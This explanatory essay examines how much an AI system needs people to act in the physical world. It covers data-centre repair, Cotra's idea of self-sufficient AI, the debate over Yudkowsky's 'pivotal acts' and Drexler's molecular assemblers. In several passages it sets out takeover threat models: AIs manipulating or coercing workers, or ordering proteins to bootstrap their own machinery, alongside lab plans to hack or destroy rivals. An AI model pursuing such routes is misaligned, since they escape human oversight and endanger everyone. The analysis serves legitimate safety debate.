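# What an AI System Could Do in the Physical World Without Human Help

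## What "without human help" means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, so it needs an actuator to change anything outside the computer. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve, a robot arm or a vehicle. Nearly all actuators are in machines that people installed and that break down without human maintenance. The computers that run AI also depend on people. Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, and data centres depend on power stations, chip factories and mines where people work.

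AI safety researchers have not settled how much of that human labour an AI could do without. The answer affects how much harm a system with bad aims could do. It also matters to the debate over "pivotal acts", which are actions that would secure a good long-run outcome from AI or greatly raise the chance of one.

What AI systems can do at a computer is far better understood than what they could do about a physical problem such as a broken water pump. As of December 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The safety organisation Redwood Research reported in the spring, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that AIs could often complete very large software tasks if the result was easy to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation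 group METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

### A failed cooling pump

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and pumps circulate water or another coolant to carry it away. Instruments usually detect a failing pump before a person does. *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* (Mainali, 2026) describes how measurements of the coolant can reveal a clogged filter or a weakening pump while the temperature of the chips still looks normal. If the pump then stops, a well-designed system has a spare. The equipment maker Vertiv describes a common arrangement called N+1, in which a site that needs four cooling units installs five so that four can carry the load when one fails. Nobody has had to do any physical work so far, but the broken pump still needs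 fixing and the site no longer has a spare.

So somebody goes to look at the pump. University of Iowa Health Care's *Failure of Water Pump* is a procedure for hospital engineers, but pumps fail in much the same way in hospitals and data centres. The engineer starts at the monitoring screen and soon moves to the machine itself, checking whether control power is reaching the motor, then the fuses, the breakers and the variable speed drive. If the pump has to come out, the *FusionCol8000-E240 Modular Indirect Evaporative Cooling System User Manual* (2021), for a data-centre cooling unit, explains how to replace it. The technician drains the tank, taps Shutdown on the unit's screen and turns off a separate switch, because the unit stays live after the on-screen shutdown. The technician then opens the door, takes the cover off the connection box, removes the cables and the pump, and reverses these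 steps to install the new one. Back at the screen, the technician resets the counter of running hours, taps Start and watches for alarms.

Software could handle the taps on the screen, but the rest is manual work and requires a replacement pump that someone has made, ordered and delivered. One Google advertisement for a mechanical facilities technician, at $105,000 to $145,000 a year, lists maintaining water pumps and repairing piping among the duties.

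Real failures are less orderly than the manual suggests. On 18 December 2022, the date on Alibaba Cloud's *The refrigeration equipment failure in the PCCW IDC site* (2022), cooling failed at a Hong Kong data centre that the company used. *Alibaba Cloud Hong Kong Region Outage Postmortem*, by Wukong Talks Architecture, gives the sequence. The first temperature alarm came at 08:56. At 09:09 the on-site contractor tried to switch to the backup chillers but failed, because water had run low and air had blocked the circuit they shared with the main chillers. The chiller vendor's staff arrived at 12:30, topped up the water and bled the air out by hand, but the system remained unstable. Heat set off a sprinkler in one compartment at 14:47. The vendor then had to repair the automatic controls as well, unlocking logic that prevented anyone from starting a single chiller on its own. All four chillers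 were cooling normally by 18:55, ten hours after the first alarm.

When a data centre overheats, software can allow time for repairs by moving the computing to a cooler facility, if one is available. In May 2026, an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia overheated, and engineers rerouted customers' traffic to other facilities while the company worked to restore cooling, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*.

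The number of people on site matters too. Data Center Dynamics reported that after a 2023 outage in Sydney, Microsoft concluded that its night team, as few as three people, had been too small to restart the chillers in time, and raised it to seven. *How data center pros handle a snow day* (Hurley, 2026) describes technicians in North Carolina who slept at their data centre during a blizzard in January 2026 and made rounds every hour. On one round they found diesel fuel starting to gel in a line and restarted the generator to get the fuel moving. "We need people," the operations chief of another firm, DataBank, told Hurley.

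Any account of how much an AI system depends on people should also count the failures people cause. CME Group's futures exchanges stopped for more than ten hours in November 2025 because staff and contractors at an Illinois data centre had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). A data centre with no people in it would avoid that sort of accident, but it would also have nobody to drain the cooling towers.

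### Four degrees of independence

"Without human help" could describe a control system that starts a spare pump with nobody watching, or a world in which machines make the pumps. This section separates four degrees of independence and applies each to the same task, building a new power line. The task is relevant because an AI system would need electricity to grow.

An AI might act only through networked equipment that people maintain. It could plan the route of a new power line, work out the loads and draft the permit applications. On a grid with remote-controlled switches, it could also send more power down existing lines. But it could not build the new line, or even put up a pole, because it can physically do only what the connected equipment can already do, and only for as long as people keep that equipment in repair.

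An AI that can pay, persuade or deceive people can get a power line built much as a client does now, by placing orders with contractors who send crews to do the work. Early versions of this exist at a small scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions a real café and shop where AI managers deal with the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A more extreme version is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under moment-by-moment instruction from an AI. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, imagine workers with earpieces and head-mounted cameras who need no expertise because the AI supplies it.

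This arrangement is weak because it depends on people who are willing, or fooled, and who are in the right places. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives the examples of climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable and of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site. Our power line needs a crew along the route and more workers wherever the wire and the transformers come from. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She wants someone to map the work properly, because coercion or willing defectors could supply a few thousand people but not millions.

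If robots that people build and repair could dig the holes, set the poles and string the wire, the line would go up with no human on the site, and perhaps the next several lines would too. Then the robots would start to wear out, and the AI would still need human mechanics. Lee's example is a machine that runs for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. Data centres are some way short even of this. Meta has been trying out robots for simple technicians' tasks, including a finger-like device that presses power buttons, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that the company's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and that their greyscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one.

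Self-sufficiency means no people are involved at all. To build a power line this way, machines have to make the poles, aluminium, insulators and transformers, mine and smelt the materials for them, and build and repair the robots that do all this. Stringing the wire is a minor part of the job. Someone can therefore consistently believe that robots will soon build power lines and that self-sufficiency is decades away.

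An AI need not move through these degrees in order, and it could combine them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) points out that AIs might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Dependence on people therefore doesn't by itself make a system safe. It does rule out killing everyone, at least for an AI whose aims require it to keep running, because the AI would eventually stop running without people to maintain it.

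### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed her definition because she found arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" had arrived too vague to be worth having. Her essay defines a self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The AI production chain is everything needed to make and run AI, from mines and materials through chip factories and their suppliers to power stations, data centres and repair.

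To meet the definition, AIs would have to both maintain themselves and grow without human help. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the machines inside them, and keep doing so indefinitely. At first, the AIs could grow without more chips by making their models smaller or their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and build power stations and buildings for the chips. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with their own pollution, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

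The word "indefinitely" makes Cotra's test hard to pass. A population of AIs that could run for twenty years on stockpiled spare parts would fail it, even though twenty years is a long time for many other purposes. She regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more directly for policy.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built and handed over to AI, as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI systems were good enough to run every power station by operating robots, but people kept running the stations themselves. If all the people then died, the AIs would have to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra allows that they might find a clever way around this. But although AIs in that world would be capable of self-sufficiency, they would not be self-sufficient under her definition, because that capability had not been deployed.

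Data centres are a clear example of the gap. The Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates them, surveyed more than 600 operators. IEEE Spectrum reported in December 2025 that only one in three would trust AI to control equipment, and only 14% would trust it to change the equipment's configuration. The survey measured trust, and an operator could distrust software that was able to do the work.

Cotra accepts a milestone that depends on deployment because she expects only a short gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she argues, AI companies and chip factories will race to automate, and regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most. She expects that period to be confusing, with robots everywhere, a few humans still doing odd jobs throughout the production chain, and nobody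 sure whether those humans are replaceable. The survey is mild evidence that the gap will be longer, though it covers cautious people's views of the AI of 2025, and they may think differently of software with a long record of reliability.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses a thought experiment to measure how much people matter to a sector of the economy, not just whether they are involved. She imagines removing all the humans from the sector and asks how far output would fall. In farming, it would fall by 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but with nobody to operate the tractors and combine harvesters, everyone would starve, just as they would have then.

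She calls the first departure from that figure "adequacy." A sector reaches it when machines alone produce something, even if slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans would, though people may still be better at many of the subtasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human teamed with a computer does no harm by deferring to it on every move, but the computer wins more games per dollar without the human.

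These figures are not shares of the work, so a sector in which machines do 90% is not necessarily nine-tenths of the way to running itself. In Cotra's farming example, taking away the machines would also be ruinous. She expects that yields would drop by well over 90% if farmers went back to medieval methods. The losses from removing people and from removing machines add up to far more than 100% because each makes the other productive. A sector can automate almost everything and still produce nothing without people, if all the other work depends on the part they do.

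The test has to run long enough for things to break, which isn't obvious from the farming example. A data centre whose staff vanished tonight would probably still be running in the morning. When the first pump failed, the spare would take over its load, and the trouble would come with later failures. Cotra gives a similar example from AI research. She thinks, though she isn't certain, that AI agents left to do the research alone would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. Adequacy would also be hard to notice when it came, since no company would hand its research over to machines that could only just manage it.

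The stages apply to any sector, but Cotra singles out AI research and AI production, her name for the AI production chain. Adequacy across that whole chain would come close to bare self-sufficiency, but adequacy requires only some output, while a self-sufficient population has to build at least as fast as its equipment wears out. She thinks AI research, which is largely done at a computer, is already very near adequacy. AI production includes mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing. She expects highly capable AIs to learn those skills from much less data than today's systems need. The main remaining job would then be to put AI in enough places and make enough actuators for it to operate. She and Lee disagree by decades about how long that would take.

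## Pivotal acts and the physical powers they assume

Cotra's stages measure how well a whole sector could run without people. But an AI that couldn't run a mine or a chip factory might still change history with a single very large act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the California nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a good act of this kind a "pivotal act". He expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims they intend. In 2021 he held that humanity would survive only if the first people to build such an AI used it to perform a pivotal act.

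### A deliberately narrow definition

In *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check a claim about the next billion years, but he judges examples by a more practical test, asking whether the best strategy after the act would differ drastically from the best strategy before it.

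He calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might prefer to write about driverless cars putting truckers out of work, because that paper is sure to get finished. If the funder objects that this has little to do with extinction, the researcher can reply that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each claim may be true, but the paper is still only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome.

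Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Dealing continues until an ace turns up, and a red ace is good while a black one is fatal. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable without being pivotal. The entry sets no threshold between the two.

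Until 2021, "pivotal" could describe an AI destroying the world as well as one saving it. This left researchers without a clear term for the actions that led to good outcomes, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those. The change matters for estimates of the physical power an AI would need, because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. An AI that has to stop every dangerous project without harming anyone must take account of bystanders, whom a destructive AI can ignore.

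The entry lists several achievements that wouldn't count as pivotal acts, such as curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. None of them would solve alignment or stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky wanted the concept of a pivotal act mainly to help with a question about AI design. He says anyone can make a perfectly safe AI if it needn't do anything important, and gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI safe if it can do anything. Researchers working on "limited AI" look for an act between these extremes that is big enough to matter, yet narrow enough that an AI able to do it, and not certain other things, would be much safer to build. He warns that such an act is hard to find because most interesting tasks turn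 out to need general abilities.

### The standard examples

In Arbital's most detailed example, an AI can build molecular nanotechnology but does not model human minds in any detail. Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines of molecular size that would build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The operators ask the AI for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher 5,000 years of thought in six months.

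The fifty researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. Yudkowsky counts the upload as pivotal anyway, because they would no longer be under time pressure. But the upload only postpones part of the physical problem. Once the researchers had a solution, somebody would still have to build the AI it described and deal with everyone who was building a different one.

The best-known example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo began a series of long written debates. Ngo, who worked on AI governance, took the more optimistic side. Yudkowsky's example in those debates was a swarm of tiny self-copying machines, released into the open air and used only to melt GPUs.

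He didn't propose doing it, because machines roaming the whole planet would meet so many complications that making them safe would be needlessly hard. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it. He uses this one to indicate how much power is needed, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he calls it a mild overestimate. The example also lets him be frank about politics, since he thinks no mainstream politician would discuss any act strong enough to work.

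Melting the chips once wouldn't be enough, because factories could make more, and engineers might disguise new chips or train AI on ordinary processors. The machines would have to stay in place and adapt to whatever people tried next. Existing armed forces could bomb the world's chip factories, but that wouldn't be enough either, because people would rebuild them.

Other proposals aim only to buy time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* considers a limited AI built only to remove the pressure from rival projects, so that its designers can build the next AI slowly. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes such plans, lists ways of doing this by force in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). A lab could hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, flood the media with campaigns to have them shut down by law, or threaten them.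 Hacking needs no new factories, but it would have to reach every serious project, including offline backups, and it would leave most of the chips intact.

Ngo suggested two political routes. One was to monitor every potential project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in private. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations alarming enough that the people in charge would slow AI down. He predicted that Yudkowsky would think neither was pivotal enough.

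The people who discuss these acts rarely spell out the physical requirements, so most of the entries below are inferences from their descriptions.

| Act | New manufacturing | Reach across borders | Secrecy | Speed | Human cooperation | Possible with today's industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fifty uploaded researchers | Brain scanners, and computers doing the work of half a million brains | None at first | Useful | Must finish before rivals catch up | Volunteers and operators | No |
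| Melting AI chips with tiny machines | Self-copying machines unlike anything in production | Everywhere, for as long as the ban lasts | Needed until release | Fast enough that nobody can hide chips | Almost none | No |
| Hacking rival projects | None | Every serious project | Essential | Nearly simultaneous | Little, though people keep the networks running | Yes, but the effect would fade |
| Monitoring or a slowdown agreed by governments | Little, perhaps equipment for inspecting chips | Through governments | None, since openness helps | Months or years | Very high | Yes |

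The table shows that a developer that wants to stop everyone else without asking permission needs machines that nobody has, while a plan that uses existing machines either has only a temporary effect or needs a great many people to agree. One commenter on Critch's post argued that unlimited technical ability would remove the need for political ability, and vice versa, so any realistic plan has to combine the two. Conventional robots don't solve this problem, because a force large enough to seize the world's data centres would take a long time to build and would be hard to hide.

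### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act would be something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that there are none.

Because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He argues that the leader must therefore stop them, since building something harmless would leave them free to continue. People can't do this unaided because their opponents are about as capable as they are, and if they could, they would have no reason to wait for AI. So the AI must work out something that people could not have worked out for themselves.

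Yudkowsky thinks this is dangerous because skills carry over from one task to another. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and an AI that can invent machines to hunt down GPUs can also think about the people who might switch it off. Its makers would have to design it not to use that ability against them. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that stays stable only while its design keeps it stable. They also couldn't train it by trial and error, because other people would notice well before it had failed a thousand times to destroy the world's GPUs.

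Yudkowsky told Ngo that an act large enough to matter would take an AI noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering. This claim is about physics as well as minds, and whether molecular machines are feasible is disputed separately. If they are impossible, or would take decades of laboratory work, it doesn't follow that a weaker AI could perform such an act. A lone developer would be left with hacking, persuasion and threats, and Yudkowsky thinks some of these would need a more dangerous AI. He chose nanoengineering partly because he considers it less dangerous for a superintelligence to think about than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail.

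The leader has to hurry because a rival's AI would otherwise destroy the world, but the rival's AI would need physical powers too. If no AI can build much without years of human labour, people would have longer to react to a bad one, and a weaker response might be enough. Yudkowsky's answer is that a sufficiently capable mind with even a modest connection to the world would soon find a way to act independently of human infrastructure. This assumption supports both the threat and the remedy, so someone who doubts it has as much reason to doubt that a pivotal act is necessary as to doubt that one is possible. Even if the assumption is wrong, some danger would remain, because a bad AI could still act through people.

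Yudkowsky's shakiest premise, which has little to do with physics, is that if people could stop dangerous AI projects without AI's help, they could do it now. When Ngo asked about an AI that only writes plans for humans to carry out, Yudkowsky replied that either the plan was easy to think of, in which case people could already have followed it, or it was hard to think of, in which case the AI had to understand a dangerous amount about the world. But a plan can be easy to think of and still impossible until opinions or costs change. Governments already know how to inspect buildings and count chips. An AI that made inspection cheaper, or made the danger obvious, wouldn't have to think of anything people couldn't.

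### What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Ngo proposed alignment research as a pivotal act. He argued that AI could become far better than people at understanding the world before it became good at pursuing power, because training on mathematics and science doesn't reward power-seeking the way human evolution did. Yudkowsky thought alignment research would require an AI to work in the most dangerous areas, and that anyone who could make such an AI safe should use it for something easier first.

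Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics, agreeing that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the outside world. He said that if anyone could name a pivotal act that consisted only of a machine-checkable proof, it would immediately become the line of research to pursue, but he knew of no such act. In a later exchange with Ngo, he said he was comfortable with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachinery, because only the nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact.

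An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both thought AI could master mathematics early. Yudkowsky had said he would be very surprised if designing nanotechnology were easier than keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics. They disagreed about what would come next. Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would take new concepts and new questions in areas where nobody could supply a billion training examples, and he thought an AI that could manage that would also notice that the world contained humans. Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to find increasingly clever ways of getting narrow systems to do more of the work.

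Ngo also complained that the framing "builds in doom by default" because it assumes that the world ends unless somebody can name the act that saves it, so any uncertainty about how events will unfold counts in favor of pessimism. He expected people to see better responses as they learned more about AI, much as arms control became easier to plan once people knew how uranium enrichment worked. Yudkowsky answered that complicated things are not generally easier for governments to control, although he accepted that a narrow supply chain for AI chips might help.

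Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the discussion, thought two deeper disagreements were behind it. The first was whether deep general intelligence would quickly make AI systems dangerous, and whether people would build such systems before anything weaker had ended the danger. The second was how easily politics or harmless AI could end the danger.

### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe AI if the world lets every project continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first lab with a safe AI should shut down the others by force.

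He is mainly concerned with the years before the act. A lab with such a plan has to recruit people who are willing to attack other companies. They would make poor partners for outside institutions, and as the lab grew they would start to distrust one another. If they got hold of a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Departing staff would carry news of the plan to rival labs. People there would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would race harder.

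Critch also denies that a lab would have to act alone. A lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it can destroy anyone's hardware, and it can show these to influential outsiders who then help to bring in regulation. He supports humanity having some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

Commenters mostly criticized his hopes for outsiders. One wrote that people talk about pivotal acts because they are more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not because they are committing a fallacy, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critics also pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though its risks are easier to understand than those of AI and it has no giant industry behind it. Another commenter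 asked why rivals had to be shut down, since a safe AI with a lead might strengthen the world's defences, deter attacks and broker agreements. The same commenter later conceded that being careful might let less cautious projects overtake it.

None of this affects Critch's point about intentions. Even if governments are hard to persuade, a plan to attack one's competitors may still make everyone less safe. Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that AI companies already have plenty of reasons to race, so one more won't matter much, or that a lone act is so much more likely to succeed that it is worth the hostility. The second reply assumes that a lone lab could obtain the machines to carry out the act, but the acts that need the least agreement from governments also need the most implausible hardware.

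Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described the alternative he prefers, using the example of an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would disable any computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part of it. He argues that the distributed version is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and more practical because it doesn't raise fears that a single group is trying to take charge.

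Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another commenter doubted that the detectors could work, because any system complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

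He is right that sharing out the coercion doesn't remove it. But Critch's claim was comparative, and it holds up better than his example. A country that agrees to inspections can see what the inspectors are doing and object, which is more than it could do about a swarm of machines released by a company. Physical feasibility also partly supports Critch, because existing industry could probably build much of the hardware for such a network, although nobody knows how to build the detector.

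### Would one act be enough?

Some critics think the idea of a pivotal act gives a false picture of how things become safe. A nuclear power station is safe mostly because engineers have added many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing the next, although firefighters might still prevent a disaster in an emergency. AI risk could fall in a similar way, through many measures that nobody would recognise as decisive at the time. On this view, finding a single pivotal act is a more clearly defined problem than reducing risk through many measures, but it is also harder to solve.

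Defenders of pivotal acts answer that a long list of helpful measures can still fall short, and that somebody has to ask how the period of danger ends. This is a fair demand, and the power station is an easier case than AI, since one operator is responsible for all its layers of protection and nobody is responsible for all the world's AI projects. But a combination of controls could meet the demand without a single decisive act, provided someone can explain why the controls would be enough together.

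Even a successful act might gain less time than its planners hoped. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* distinguishes between pressure from rivals and "internal time pressure", and argues that an AI could remove the first completely without gaining much time. For example, the fifty uploads would live through 5,000 years together in six months of outside time. They could easily split into factions, come to value different things, or decide that an unfinished design was good enough. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require a pivotal act to produce a long delay, so the upload might still count as one, but a long delay was the main reason for wanting it.

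### The turn to an international halt

MIRI's leaders no longer look to AI to prevent a catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Another long-standing defender of pivotal acts has written that alignment now looks too difficult for humanity to rely on an AI to perform one. They would rather stop AI development and work on enhancing human intelligence until a later generation can handle the problem.

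Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts included both stopping hostile superintelligences and enhancing human intelligence. These are still goals, but the proposals for who would carry them out have changed. A halt needs inspectors, customs officers, factories that report what they sell, and governments prepared to enforce the rules on one another, but it doesn't need molecular machines. It might not be pivotal in the original sense, because Arbital classes even a unified world government that monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

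Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed the prospects for such controls years earlier, when they compared AI with nuclear weapons. Ngo suggested that in the 1930s Yudkowsky would have wrongly predicted that people would have nuclear bombs in their back yards within a few decades. Yudkowsky agreed that the nuclear age had gone surprisingly well. He attributed this partly to physical luck, since not every country can mine uranium and centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed countries. AI chips have some of the same advantages for control if only a few companies can make them.

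He then said AI would be harder to control because, unlike bombs, it produces more and more wealth as its owners make it more powerful, until at some unmarked point it destroys the world. AI also improves through software, not just hardware. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. If that continued, a limit on computing power would be 44 times looser seven years after governments signed it. Yudkowsky thought that great powers that controlled all the training chips could prevent a disaster for that long if they weren't tempted by more powerful AI and knew exactly where the danger began. After a deeper change in methods, they might have to police individual GPUs.

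The history of arms control suggests that enforcing a halt would matter more than how it was worded. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the treaty against biological weapons had no means of verification and failed to stop the Soviet programme, while nuclear and chemical agreements included verification that worked. He could easily imagine countries signing a pleasant statement of AI safety principles and then building the dangerous systems anyway.

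## The view that a superintelligence could build its own tools from biology

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could soon do without the chips and factories people have built. In his view, the number of robots that exist when it arrives hardly matters, because it could make its own actuators, starting from the molecular machinery inside living cells. If he is right, inspectors who count chips and visit factories could not stop an AI once it no longer needed those chips and factories.

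### The argument from algae

Self-copying factories already exist. Many algae are single cells a few thousandths of a millimetre across that run on sunlight, take their materials from air and water, and make more algae without human help. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins. A bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second and gets about one in 2,000 wrong, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. At that speed, it could assemble its own weight in protein in roughly five to twelve minutes.

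No robot factory can do anything like this. The algae would keep growing if every human died tomorrow, whereas the data centres would stop running. The algae show that a microscopic, solar-powered industry that runs without people is physically possible. Yudkowsky also claims that a mind with a deep enough understanding of molecular design could make such an industry produce what the mind wanted, and could then improve the industry itself.

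Yudkowsky argues that evolution could have missed better machinery than the cell's, in a long comment on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, an essay by one of his critics. Natural selection works through small changes, each of which has to be an advantage by itself. A freely rotating wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. An engineer would design them together, but Yudkowsky knows of only three cases in which evolution produced such a wheel. Two of them are molecular: the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel and the motor that turns a bacterium's tail. Both were so useful that life has kept them ever since.

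His account of how an AI would start has changed little over the years. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical 2023 review by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, quoted a version that was already about ten years old. In that version, the AI designs proteins that work as simple machines and orders them from companies that make such molecules for any paying laboratory. Those machines build better ones, and after a few rounds the AI has machinery that no longer depends on proteins.

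Even this story begins with human help. The companies' staff fill the order, and in Yudkowsky's version in *AGI Ruin*, a person who doesn't know an AI is involved does a small piece of laboratory work. The AI goes from paying or fooling people to being self-sufficient, with almost no period of relying on robots that people repair.

He and Soares put the case more broadly in 2025. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online companion to their book's chapter "We'd Lose", discusses technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. They expect a superintelligence to exploit whatever people understand poorly, especially biology, psychology and computer security, according to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*. They also expect it to prefer automated infrastructure to human workers, as SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes. A reviewer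 in Lawfare replied that the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed. The broader argument doesn't depend on any particular machine, which makes it harder to refute or check than the one about proteins.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

The first step of Yudkowsky's route uses machinery like a cell's, and the last uses machinery that is stiff and strong like diamond. These are separate claims, and the evidence for the first is much better, since cells already work and people can redesign parts of them. The idea of rigid molecular machinery comes mainly from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler.

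Drexler suggested in a 1981 paper that chemists could build complex structures by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "molecular assemblers" that would do this and could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He foresaw tiny robots clearing deposits from people's arteries, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described the engineering, including motors and gears made of diamond-like carbon, as Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* recounts.

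In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until the right ones collide. Drexler proposed using conveyors and positioning arms to bring them together, so that they would react only where the designer intended. He calculated that these reactions could happen millions of times a second with very few errors. Machines with moving parts a million times smaller can also cycle a million times as often, so a factory made of them would process its own weight in materials a million times as fast.

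Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He pictured them picking up atoms with fingers that were themselves made of atoms, so the fingers needed to control a reaction wouldn't all fit. The fingers would also be too sticky to release an atom that had bonded to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which the two men debated the question.

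Drexler replied that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing needs to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers, and he argued that assemblers would too.

Smalley argued that if assemblers were like enzymes, they would need water, and water-based chemistry can't make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. He asked how such a machine could build a radio or a laser. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work dry. Smalley thought this was worse, because pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He wrote that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "a very, very short list".

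Drexler had the better argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's point about the list is much stronger. It concerns how many reactions a machine can carry out reliably by position alone. Only laboratory work can show that, and very little had been done by 2003.

### From Nottingham to Ottawa

For the next twenty years the results mostly favoured Smalley. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle that set out in the early 2000s to build Drexler's factory from diamond. The group hoped to have large numbers of tools assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its publications were theoretical.

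One of these papers simulated a tool that was meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks when you can only hold a brick by gluing your hand to it. You then glue the brick to the wall, pull, and hope the right joint breaks. In the simulation, the tool pulled the carbon back off four times out of five, although a later paper by the group found that the tool worked every time. The tools would also have stuck to one another if they touched.

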